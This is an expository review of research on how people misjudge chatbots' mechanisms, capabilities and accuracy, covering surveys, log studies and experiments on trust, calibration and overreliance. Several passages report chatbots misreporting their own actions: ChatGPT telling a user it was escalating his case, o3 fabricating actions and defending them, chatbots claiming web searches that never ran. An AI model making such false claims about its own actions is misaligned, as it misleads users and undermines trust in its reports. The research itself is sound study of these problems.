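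Attempts to model users predate LLMs. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) describes researchers' formal models of what a user's mental model might be. But modeling how users picture an AI system, and how that picture changes as they interact with it, is still a research challenge according to *A Workflow for Building Computationally Rational Models of Human Behavior*.

Simulated users could still help with preliminary testing. They can hold thousands of long conversations with a product, and testers can search the transcripts for false statements it makes about itself, such as the claim to Allan Brooks that it was escalating his case. This search finds messages that are likely to mislead, but testers still need human users to find out whether people believe those messages. Before replacing people in the test itself, a developer would have to give human and simulated users the same conversations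 and show that the simulation predicts which forecasts people get wrong, including for a model that was not used to tune it. Matching people's average overconfidence would not be enough, because a simulated group could also average 0.15 while being overconfident about entirely different answers.

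## Mistakes about what a system can do

People often base their expectations of a chatbot on a guess about how it works. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and Tavern Research, a polling firm, asked a nationally representative sample of 2,301 American adults what an AI is doing when it responds to a prompt. *How do people think AI works?*, an analysis of the data they released, reports that 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 28% thought it guesses which words should come next, 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background writes each answer.

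Using chatbots did not seem to correct these beliefs. Among regular users, 27% chose word prediction and 44% chose the database, almost the same as in the whole sample. Only 51% of respondents knew that AI "hallucination" means making things up. Non-users did slightly better than users on this question (52% against 49%), though the difference could be chance. Frequent users did better only on the question of how AI learns to write. In the whole sample, 39% knew that it learns from huge amounts of text, while a third thought programmers wrote down rules.

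### What each belief leads a user to expect

Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a database may expect it to give the same answer every time they ask a question, and to say so when it doesn't know. Both expectations are wrong, and the second is more dangerous because a model can make up an answer. Thinking of a chatbot as a database should also make them doubt that it could fix a program they wrote this morning, since no database could already hold the corrected version. One false belief about how a chatbot works can therefore make a person overestimate its reliability and underestimate the range of things it can do.

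The analysis of the Searchlight data draws only the first of these conclusions, that people who believe a chatbot uses a database will probably trust its output too much. This is plausible, but the published results do not test it, because they do not compare respondents' beliefs about the mechanism with their predictions of what a chatbot would get right. Some people may also answer "database" in a poll but not think of it when they use a chatbot.

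The rarer beliefs also have consequences. People who think a chatbot follows a script may assume that its maker approved every sentence in advance and that it can't handle unusual requests. The 6% who think a human writes the replies may assume that someone will notice if they describe an emergency. Allan Brooks believed something similar when ChatGPT told him it was escalating his case.

People who chose word prediction picked the best description of the model, but it no longer fully describes the product. In 2023, OpenAI began offering ChatGPT subscribers a tool for running Python code, which it later switched on by default. A user who thinks "it only guesses words" may make the mistake Lin describes and conclude that a product with web search can't know today's exchange rate. Someone who thinks the product looks things up would correctly expect it to find the rate, for a reason that is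 partly true.

The pollsters did not ask for predictions about a particular product, so the survey does not show that 72% of Americans misjudge what chatbots can do.

### Features the product does not have

Researchers can check beliefs about features more easily, because a product either has a feature or lacks it. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Alves and colleagues, 2025) looked for such beliefs in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The conversations were with a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It could only read and write text, so it couldn't fulfill requests to open web pages, run programs or recall an earlier conversation.

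The researchers sampled 500 conversations that involved Python code and excluded 92 that were not in English or not really about Python. In 50 of the remaining 408, about one in eight, at least two researchers agreed that the user's requests might reflect one or more misconceptions.

| What the user seemed to expect | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Opening a web address, or knowing how a web page is built | 20 |
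| Finding errors that appear only when a program runs | 14 |
| Calculating the value of an algebraic expression | 7 |
| Running a program | 4 |
| Remembering a separate conversation | 4 |
| Producing an image or other non-text output | 3 |
| Using software on the user's own machine | 3 |

One user gave the name of a data file and a link to its GitHub page, and asked for a line plot of one column. Another asked for a meteogram, a chart of the weather over time, for the port of Genoa on one day in 2020.

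The chatbot's replies sometimes made the mistake harder to notice. One user linked to the well-known Titanic passenger dataset and asked for a program to predict who survived. The researchers were confident that the models had been trained on this dataset, so a good program would have seemed to prove that the chatbot had opened the link. Another user asked what "75% exponential" equates to. The chatbot wrote a short Python program and gave its output as 2.117, although it could not run the program. The number is correct (*e* to the power 0.75 is about 2.117), so a user who checked it would have had good reason to conclude, wrongly, that the chatbot could run code.

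These counts are rough. People may paste a link just to see what happens, and "remove all errors" may be a figure of speech. When three other members of the team labelled 29 of the conversations, their agreement with the original labels ranged from 0.43 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.67. Some beliefs are also easier to detect from requests than others. People can believe that a longer prompt always gives a better answer without saying so in a prompt, and O'Brien and colleagues found no strong evidence in the logs of misconceptions about language models in general.

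The counts also describe one product in one period. Someone who pastes a GitHub link into an assistant with web search is not making a mistake, and someone who learned in 2023 that chatbots can't open links may now be copying out pages for no reason. The difficulty remains because products with nearly identical interfaces still differ in what they can access. O'Brien and colleagues began with a workshop of about 45 software engineering researchers, and add their own anecdotes. One of them knew a colleague who expected an employer's chatbot to have access to all the organisation's data. Another colleague believed that uploading a data file to a university's chatbot would stop it making things up about that data. They also mention a programmer who thought GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, ignored the comments in his code. He underestimated what it could read, as did the programmer with the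 .gitignore file.

### Asking the chatbot about itself

Asking a chatbot what it can do can be an unreliable way to find out. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that users who type "What version of GPT are you?" may think of the question as a system command that retrieves a stored fact. But the model generates this reply in the same way as any other. Its training may have ended before the developer built the product around it, so it may not have learned the product's current features. If the developer has listed those features in the model's standing instructions, the model can repeat them. Otherwise, it may produce a plausible list of its own, and the user can't tell which kind of list they received.

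One of the researchers described a chatbot that told a user a task would take several weeks. The user returned weeks later to ask for an update. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how a chatbot's false claim about itself can lead a user to a belief they probably would not have formed alone.

Chatbots can also give false accounts of what they have just done. O'Brien and colleagues quote an outside analysis of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, which found that it "frequently fabricates actions it took to fulfill user requests" and defends the fabrications when challenged. They also cite a study of programmers who described ChatGPT as running Google searches when web search was off, according to the logs. A follow-up question such as "did you really check?" is therefore a weak test. A better test is a task that the chatbot can't complete without the feature in question, such as reporting what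 is on a web page that the user published an hour ago.

### How people generalise from one answer to another

People also judge a system by asking it a few questions and inferring from the answers what else it can do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call this the human generalization function, and argue that a model's usefulness depends on how well its abilities match those inferences.

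An ordinary benchmark gives every model the same questions. Let t(x) be 1 if a model answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let p(x) be the share of the test that question x makes up. Then:

Benchmark performance = sum over questions of p(x) × t(x)

In real use, people choose the questions, and their choices depend on the model. If h(x | f) is the share of question x among everything people ask model f, then:

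Human-deployed performance = sum over questions of h(x | f) × t(x)

A person's choice to use model f for question x depends on b(x | f), the probability she gives to the model answering x correctly. She might use the model whenever this probability is above some threshold. If she then sees how the model answers a different question, x′, her belief about x becomes b(x | x′, f). The human generalization function is the rule by which she forms this new belief from what she saw.

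Vafa and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary models. The weaker one answers every arithmetic question correctly and fails at everything else. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user tries the weaker model and correctly concludes that it is good only for arithmetic. She tries the stronger one and concludes that it can do all mathematics. Suppose there are 100 questions of each type:

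| Model and what she uses it for | Questions asked | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, arithmetic only | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Stronger model, all three subjects | 300 | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| Stronger model, only the two subjects it can do | 200 | 200 | 0 | 100% |
| Stronger model, arithmetic only | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% |

On a benchmark of all 300 questions, the stronger model would score 67% and the weaker model 33%. When the user works with them, the stronger model scores 67% and the weaker model 100%, even though the stronger model can answer every question the weaker one can and more. The stronger model scores lower only because of her false belief about single-variable calculus.

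Whether she is worse off depends on how harmful the wrong answers are, since the stronger model also gave her 100 extra right answers. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one −c, the weaker model is worth 100 to her and the stronger one 200 − 100c. The stronger model is better if c is less than 1. That might be true for someone who wants ideas for a birthday party, but for drug doses c is far above 1.

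Vafa and colleagues also prove that this kind of reversal is possible for any two models where the better one gets right everything the worse one does, as long as the better model gets something wrong and the worse one gets something right. The ranking flips if people give the better model only a question it fails and the worse one only a question it can answer. The proof allows any choice of questions, however perverse, so the researchers needed data on how people actually generalise.

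### What the survey data show

Respondents saw a question and estimated how likely a large language model (LLM) was to answer it correctly. They then saw how an LLM had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The dataset contains 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, on subjects ranging from law and medicine to logic puzzles.

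For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used its predictions to select more of those pairs. On a separate test set, BERT reached an AUC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance, so people's generalisations follow patterns that a program can learn. Respondents' comments give some idea of these patterns. One wrote, "This question is just math, it should know", and another wrote, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

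Some of people's inferences from one task to another were badly wrong. After seeing Meta's Llama-2 70B model work out an economic quantity correctly, people became more confident that it could do a basic arithmetic problem, but it got that problem wrong. The model also correctly tracked a series of position swaps in a football team, then failed on an almost identical puzzle.

A smaller experiment suggests why. The researchers showed people answers to chemistry questions and logic puzzles without saying whether a human or an LLM had written them. Across 585 pairs of questions, people's confidence matched the abilities of other humans better than those of LLMs. Their rules for judging ability seem to work reasonably well for people, who rarely master the advanced version of a skill without the basic one.

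To compare models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's beliefs fitted each one:

Score = b if the model is right, and α × (1 − b) if it is wrong

They then averaged this over many questions and divided by the highest score possible. The weight α is how much worse it is to use a wrong answer than to miss a right one. Someone who uses a model that is right with probability b gains b and loses α × (1 − b) on average, so using it makes sense when b is at least α ÷ (1 + α). That threshold is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99.

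At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best score of eight models, 0.569, and Alpaca, a small model from Stanford, had the worst, 0.466. At the 99% threshold, Alpaca had the best score, 0.392, and GPT-4 had the worst, 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, because they get the first question right more often, which leads people to trust them more, even on questions they get wrong.

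The reversal is weaker than it sounds. The gap between the best and worst scores at the 99% threshold is only 0.013, based on 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the paper gives no margin of error. GPT-4 still ranked first at the 90% threshold, and also at 95% under a second scoring rule.

When α is 99, the score also barely reflects how many wrong answers a model gives, because almost all the weight falls on wrong answers and dividing by the highest possible score removes the effect of their number. The score is then roughly people's average doubt about each wrong answer. By this measure, people were a little over 60% confident in the wrong answers of both GPT-4 and Alpaca. GPT-4 made fewer mistakes, so someone who trusted both models in this way would probably have acted on fewer wrong answers from GPT-4. The result suggests that a stronger model's mistakes are no easier to foresee, but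 it is weaker evidence that stronger models do more harm.

There are further reasons not to apply the ranking to current products. All eight models are old. The comparison uses BERT's estimates of what people would believe after seeing a single answer, and the survey behind those estimates did not name any model. Real users know a product's reputation and see it answer hundreds of questions. They may learn where it fails, or settle on one general impression and stop looking for failures.

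### Uneven abilities in current models

The strange pattern in the calculus example is still common. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front are not steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Models of the same generation have reached gold-medal standard in a world programming final and helped make formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

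The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and counted how often a model answered all four correctly on every repeated attempt. By that standard, the same five models averaged 85.8%. A user who sees a model correctly count the mugs in one picture may reasonably, but wrongly, expect it to count them correctly in the next.

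The researchers chose the questions to produce this kind of surprise. During development, at least one of five models had to fail each original question, and reviewers had to agree that a failure would look absurd given what people think such a model can do. The second requirement nearly selects for violations of the human generalization function. We therefore can't use the scores to estimate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, and Kelly and colleagues did not measure what users expected. But the failures have a pattern that users could learn, since 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

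Users can also underestimate how well a model judges images. *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgement, found that GPT-6 Astra beat people in every category of questions about real images. On questions about which objects are closer or further left, people were right 87.2% of the time and the model 94.2%. On questions about whether objects lie within a certain distance, people's accuracy fell to 71.3% and the model's only to 85.6%. Someone who expected the model's accuracy to fall as much as her own would have underestimated it most on these harder questions. People still beat all the standard models on the simulated scenes. The comparison is approximate because people and models answered different subsets of the questions.

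### Underestimating what a system can do

Data from Vafa and colleagues suggest why an early failure can put people off a system. Wrong answers changed people's minds more often than right ones, with an average predicted chance of 46% against 32%. Failure on an easy question also tended to lower confidence on hard ones, while success on an easy question did little to raise it. This reasoning is sensible when judging a person, but with the models that Kelly and colleagues tested, it could lead a user who has watched a model miscount coffee mugs to decide against using it for mathematics.

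The harm from such a mistake is easy to miss. In the last row of the calculus table, the user has seen the stronger model fail a single-variable problem and now trusts it only with arithmetic. Her accuracy is 100%, but she has lost 100 correct answers in multivariable calculus. A formula that counts only the questions people choose to ask leaves out this loss, and a company that looks only at complaints won't see it either.

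Surveys of non-use are a poor measure of how many people underestimate AI, because many people avoid it for other reasons, such as wanting to stay in practice at writing their own letters. In Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February, 51% did not use chatbots, although 87% had heard of them. Some non-users may think chatbots are useless, while others may avoid them because they think chatbots are too capable. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI* describes a poll of nearly 52,000 Americans that found widespread worry about lost jobs and about depending on AI to think.

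Comparisons between people who do the same job are more informative. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that American workers use generative AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but that fewer than half of workers use it in most of them. If a tool helps one accountant with a task, it could probably help another, so some non-users may be wrong about what it can do for them. Employers' rules, privacy concerns and habit could also explain the difference.

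When users disagree about what AI can do, it can be hard to tell who is mistaken. The New Indian Express' *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most of their work within a year* reports on about 9,700 users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Those with at least 15 years' experience put the share of their tasks that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work did. The more experienced users may be underestimating AI, or the beginners may not yet recognise poor work. Both groups may also be right, since senior people often have harder jobs.

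Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, put mostly the same questions to 10,980 American adults and 1,334 employees of the AI developer Anthropic in August 2026. The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now. About a quarter of each thought that a current system could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*.

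This is some evidence that the public as a whole isn't far behind, but it doesn't show that either group is right. A quarter of each group said yes and the rest did not, so many people in both must be mistaken, unless they had different standards for a professional study. Anthropic's employees also sell the product, and their opinions can't replace a test of what it does.

The groups disagreed much more about the future. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of the public. By September the public figure had risen to 44% in a new sample, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. These are forecasts, so they can't yet be judged true or false, unlike beliefs about a current product. For each of the eight tasks, which ranged from routine emails to the Nobel-level discovery, between 19% and 40%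 of the public said that AI would never manage it. That answer is an underestimate for any task that a product already does.

People with more experience of AI expected more from it. Among Americans who regularly use it at work, 56% thought it would be able to do at least seven of the eight tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never tried it. Using the tools may have shown people abilities they hadn't expected. But people who thought AI could do little also had less reason to try it, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations.

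## Mistakes about when a system's answers are right

A user may know what a chatbot can do and still not know which of its answers to believe. A student who has used one all term knows that it can answer physics questions, but when it answers that two carts must have the same velocity after they collide and stick together, she still has to decide whether to believe the answer.

### What people infer from an explanation

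The carts example comes from an experiment in which Steyvers and colleagues compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own. A language model gives each answer a probability, which researchers can read but users normally don't see. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence. For trivia questions with short answers, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Participants saw only the question, the answer and a written explanation. If the explanations had conveyed the information in the probabilities, people would have told right answers from wrong ones about as well as the models did.

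They fell far short of it. The table gives calibration error (ECE), where 0 is perfect, and discrimination (AUC), where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The rows for ordinary explanations cover 122 of the 301 participants.

| Model | Whose confidence | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | The model's own | 0.104 | 0.751 |
| | People, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.589 |
| | People, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.150 | 0.694 |
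| PaLM 2 | The model's own | 0.154 | 0.746 |
| | People, ordinary explanations | 0.291 | 0.602 |
| | People, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.225 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o-mini | The model's own | 0.141 | 0.781 |
| | People, ordinary explanations | 0.165 | 0.593 |
| | People, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.111 | 0.689 |

On the multiple-choice questions, which GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered, people were poorly calibrated mainly because they were overconfident. On the trivia questions, they were almost as well calibrated as GPT-4o-mini, but no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones than they had been with the multiple-choice questions. The gap between people and models in AUC, which measures this ability, may be somewhat exaggerated if the researchers gave no credit for ties, because people often repeat round numbers such as 90% and a model's probabilities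 are rarely identical.

The other 179 participants saw explanations that varied in length and expressed confidence. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third kind gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, in about nine words. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but the extra words did not help them spot mistakes. Across the three models, their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the third kind. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that participants read the explanations superficially and treated length as a sign of quality.

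### Wording that matches the model's confidence

The researchers told the models to say that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, whatever their actual confidence. This wording strongly affected people's confidence in the answers, which was higher when the explanation sounded surer. The result suggested letting the model's probabilities decide the wording. For GPT-3.5, the best rule was "not sure" when the model's confidence was 65% or less, "somewhat sure" up to 75%, and "sure" above that.

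The researchers simulated this rule by keeping only the ratings in which the wording happened to match; they did not test it on new participants. Compared with ordinary explanations, matched wording closed about a third to two-thirds of the gap in AUC between people and models. It also reduced the calibration error for all three models, and for GPT-4o-mini, people's error was lower than the model's own.

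These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, people's AUC was 0.649 and their calibration error was 0.203, both still better than with ordinary explanations. Telling a model to sound unsure can also make its explanation worse. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity for the carts, but when the researchers asked for a short explanation that sounded unsure, it ended by giving a different option as correct.

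More accurate beliefs about when the model was right did not lead to better answers. Participants answered the multiple-choice questions after seeing the model's choice, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Wording that matched the model's confidence helped participants see which answers to doubt, but most did not know enough to find a better one. Such wording might be more useful to someone who can open a textbook or ask a colleague.

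Wording that conveys a model's confidence is also limited by how well that confidence tracks correctness. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* reports that AUCs for separating models' right answers from their wrong ones by confidence cluster between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. One study it cites found an average of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. At that average, a user whose trust matched the model's confidence exactly would still trust the wrong answer more in about one in five pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The paper recommends that a model's wording reflect whether it would give the same answer if asked again. This is achievable because it depends only on the model, but it would not warn users about mistakes the model makes consistently.

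The three models that Steyvers and colleagues tested are now old. A current model would get more of the same questions right. People who were just as confident in its answers would therefore be less overconfident, but no better at spotting its mistakes.

### False belief or unwillingness to check

Most of those participants could not have checked the multiple-choice answers from their own knowledge. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used questions that people have a better chance of working out. Its three experiments, with 1,372 participants in total, adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles have an obvious but wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot, and did so on more than half of the questions. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some questions and wrong on others.

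In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without access when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Futurism reports that in one experiment with 359 participants, people followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and faulty advice 79.8% of the time when they opened the chat. The 79.8% may include people who would have made the same mistake alone, so the 15-point drop in accuracy is a better measure of the harm from wrong advice.

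Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. The term could describe people who are sure the answer is right or people who have doubts but would rather not work through the problem, and only the first group has misjudged the chatbot.

There is evidence of both. Consulting the chatbot made people more confident even when it led them to a wrong answer, which is hard to explain if they were only saving effort. On the other hand, people who dislike effortful thinking surrendered more often. Paying participants for each correct answer and telling them how they had done seemed to reduce surrender somewhat. Because participants received the payment and the feedback together, it is hard to tell whether they learned to doubt the chatbot or tried harder.

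I would be cautious about calling the belief unreasonable, however.

Ordinary chatbots usually solve such puzzles, and participants had no reason to expect hidden instructions. They were too sure of the answer in front of them, but their view of chatbots in general could still have been fairly accurate.

Participants could check answers even more easily in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026). The 917 participants answered questions about online videos on the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. The videos lasted five minutes at most, and some lasted less than a minute. One group had only the videos, while the others could also question an AI assistant that had processed them. For one of the groups with the assistant, it was helpful for two rounds and then, without warning, gave plausible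 false answers in the third.

In that last round, participants who had not watched the relevant part of the video were right only about 20% of the time. Those who had watched it scored only 5 to 9 points below similar people without an assistant. A few people seem to have become suspicious. With short videos, participants asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part for 15.7% of answers when the assistant was deceiving them, compared with 7.9% when it was helpful. Average confidence stayed near 4.5 out of 5 throughout.

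That steady confidence is less damning than it looks, partly because some of the overconfidence had nothing to do with AI. Among people without an assistant, those who skipped the relevant part of a long video were right only about half the time, yet they were only modestly less confident than those who had watched it. Relying on the assistant was also a good policy until the third round, since a helpful assistant raised accuracy by 27 to 35 points among people who had not watched. Møller and colleagues say their results reflect trust built by earlier help. People also chose whether to watch, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

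### Why feedback matters

People might learn when to trust an AI by using it repeatedly. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence. One question was whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it were shrunk to the same size. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

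The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, true or false. In the first four conversations, it was always right, right half the time or never right. It agreed with the participant's first answer in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth, it always disagreed, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer. They had warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct and told them to think critically.

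| Experiment and adviser | Feedback after each answer | Final question | Switched: adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, GPT-4.5 | Yes | One the participant was unsure of | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, GPT-4.5 | No | One the participant was unsure of | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, GPT-4.5 | Yes | The one they were surest of and had right | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
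| 3, GPT-4.5 | No | The one they were surest of and had right | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4, GPT-5 | Yes | One they were confident about, right or wrong | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
| 4, another participant | Yes | One they were confident about, right or wrong | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

The third experiment is the fairest test of feedback because the researchers assigned it at random. With feedback, participants followed the adviser with a perfect record 67% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Likewise, in the second experiment, four wrong answers in a row made no difference on questions that participants were unsure about.

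Feedback matters because people who are convinced by a false argument will otherwise count it as good advice. More surprisingly, mistakes that people resisted didn't hurt the adviser's reputation either. In the early conversations of the third experiment, participants without feedback who disagreed with the AI accepted 81% of its true claims but only 48% of its false ones. Yet the adviser that had always been wrong was no less persuasive at the end. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

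Participants' stated opinions of the advisers were a little more accurate than their behaviour. In the second experiment, they said that the adviser with the perfect record had made fewer incorrect statements than the others, but they did not follow it more often. In the first experiment, where feedback made the errors plain, participants rated the adviser that was always wrong 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet still took its final advice 61% of the time. They also could not tell whether it had made honest mistakes or had been told to mislead them.

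Feedback on a system's past answers does not show whether its next answer is right. On the final question of the third experiment, every participant started with the correct answer, with an average confidence of 95%, and the adviser always argued for the wrong one. Participants who had learned from feedback that the adviser had a perfect record had good reason to trust it, and 67% of them switched to its wrong answer. Without feedback, only 38% followed the same kind of adviser. A user who has repeatedly confirmed that a system is reliable may therefore be especially vulnerable to its rare mistakes.

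Jones and colleagues give good reasons to think that prompt, clear feedback is uncommon in ordinary use, although they did not measure how often people get it. People often ask a chatbot about things they don't know, which makes errors hard for them to notice. The results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear. A job application may be rejected because the chatbot's cover letter was poor or because another candidate was stronger, and some questions about history or relationships never get a definite answer. According to an OpenAI report that Møller and colleagues cite, practical guidance made up 28.8% of interactions with ChatGPT and information-seeking 24.4%. People can test some practical advice quickly, such as a recipe, and a programmer can often see at once that code doesn't run, but errors are harder to catch when a program runs and gives slightly wrong results.

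The experiments probably exaggerate how easily an ordinary chatbot's mistakes mislead people. The adviser was trying to persuade the participants, most of them were students, and nobody earned more for a correct answer. All five conversations took place in one session, so the results may not apply to someone who has used the same product for a year.

### When people trust an AI too little

People can also trust an AI's answers too little. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 Americans photographs of 160 faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. An image-classifying AI then labeled each face "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimates. Half of the people pictured were over 21.

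The AI was right 76% of the time. At the end, participants who knew nothing about its record guessed 67%, and those who had read that it was right about 76% of the time guessed 68%. Both groups underestimated it most when its answer was "Under 21". That answer was right 80% of the time, but participants without the information guessed 58% on average, and those with it guessed 62%.

The information on screen may have confused participants. They were told that the AI correctly identified about 70% of the people under 21, which differs from the share of "Under 21" verdicts that were right. The AI gave that verdict to 56 of the 80 younger people and 14 of the 80 older ones, so 56 of its 70 "Under 21" verdicts, or 80%, were right. But participants who never saw the 70% figure gave even lower estimates, so confusion can't be the whole explanation.

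Participants also made too little use of the advice. Suppose someone thinks there is a 55% chance that a person is over 21, and the AI says "Under 21". It says this about 17.5% of people over 21 and 70% of people under 21. If its mistakes are unrelated to hers, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the person is over 21:

(0.55 × 0.175) ÷ (0.55 × 0.175 + 0.45 × 0.70) = 0.23

Participants whose first estimates were between 50% and 60% lowered them by only about 8 points on average, which would take an estimate of 55% to 47%. A smaller change than Bayes' rule suggests may be reasonable, because the participant and the AI are looking at the same photograph and the same misleading feature may fool both. Even so, participants' caution limited how much the AI's advice helped them. The advice raised their accuracy, measured as the share of estimates on the right side of 50%, from 61.8% to 66.2%,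 but following it every time would have raised it to 76.3%.

Participants left 78.6% of their estimates unchanged, but this figure overstates their resistance to the AI's advice because it includes cases in which the AI agreed with them. Kovach and colleagues use "automation neglect" to mean giving an AI's advice less weight than one's own information. They cite an earlier study that found the same tendency among radiologists reading X-rays.

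Older research uses a similar pair of terms, which Jones and colleagues define as trusting computers less than is rational ("algorithm aversion") and trusting them too much ("algorithm appreciation"). Researchers have found both in different circumstances, and the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues shows some of each. On the final question, participants followed GPT-5 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the same difference in record lowered the rate only from 51% to 45%. People therefore seemed to hold mistakes against the AI more than against a person. But they followed the AI with the mixed record about as often as the human with the perfect one, even though an adviser that is right half the time does no better than chance on questions with two possible answers.

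### What predicts which error people make

In all four of those experiments, people who were more confident in their own answer were harder to persuade. This protected people who were right more than it held back people who were wrong. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that an AI arguing for a false answer would persuade 82% of people who were 50% confident in the correct one, and 60% of those who were 90% confident. Among people who started with the wrong answer, an AI arguing for the correct one would persuade 83% of those who were 50% confident and 77% of those who were 90% confident. However, confidence is an unreliable protection, because participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their first answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

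Willingness to think hard also helps. Shaw and Nave found more surrender among people who trusted AI more, disliked effortful thinking or scored lower on fluid intelligence. Jones and colleagues likewise found that people who enjoy thinking were harder to persuade. Their participants who rated themselves as more expert were no harder to persuade, however, and in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, self-rated expertise made no clear difference to how well people judged the models' answers.

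The form of the advice may explain much of the contrast between the age-guessing experiment and the others. Kovach and colleagues' AI gave a four-word verdict without reasons. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, participants switched 42% of the time after a conversation with the AI but only 17% after a bare statement of its answer. The adviser also succeeded more often when its first message included flattery, but the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause. People might therefore trust the same system too little when it displays a label and too much when it argues for its answer. The tasks also differed, since most people have had more practice guessing ages than answering physics exam questions.

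The direction of the error also depends on how accurate the system is. People overestimated the models in Steyvers and colleagues' study, which used questions that the models answered correctly only 50% to 63% of the time, but underestimated the AI in Kovach and colleagues' study, which was right 76% of the time. If people expect much the same accuracy from every system, they will overrate systems on hard questions and underrate them on easy ones. GPT-4o-mini, for example, correctly answered 85% of a broader sample of the trivia questions, compared with 63% of those that participants saw.

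## Beliefs that a system understands, feels or is conscious

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, the world's first chatbot. It followed simple rules to pick out certain words that a person typed and turn them into a question about the person's life or beliefs. Many users shared intimate thoughts with it and treated it like a person. ScienceAlert's *Is AI Conscious?* recounts that Weizenbaum never intended this and that he called their emotional bonds with the program "powerful delusional thinking".

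Confiding in a program doesn't prove that someone holds a false belief about it. A user may type out her troubles because writing them down helps, as it does in a diary. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that people consistently ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to systems they acknowledge have none.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) defines the "ELIZA effect" as reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify. This definition is harder to apply to an LLM than to ELIZA, because ELIZA's mechanisms justify almost no such attributions, while specialists disagree about which ones an LLM's mechanisms justify. The paper discusses the view of the philosophers Cappelen and Dever that the impression of talking to someone soon wears off with ELIZA but survives long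 conversations with an LLM. Freire and colleagues reply that better conversation could simply make the illusion stronger.

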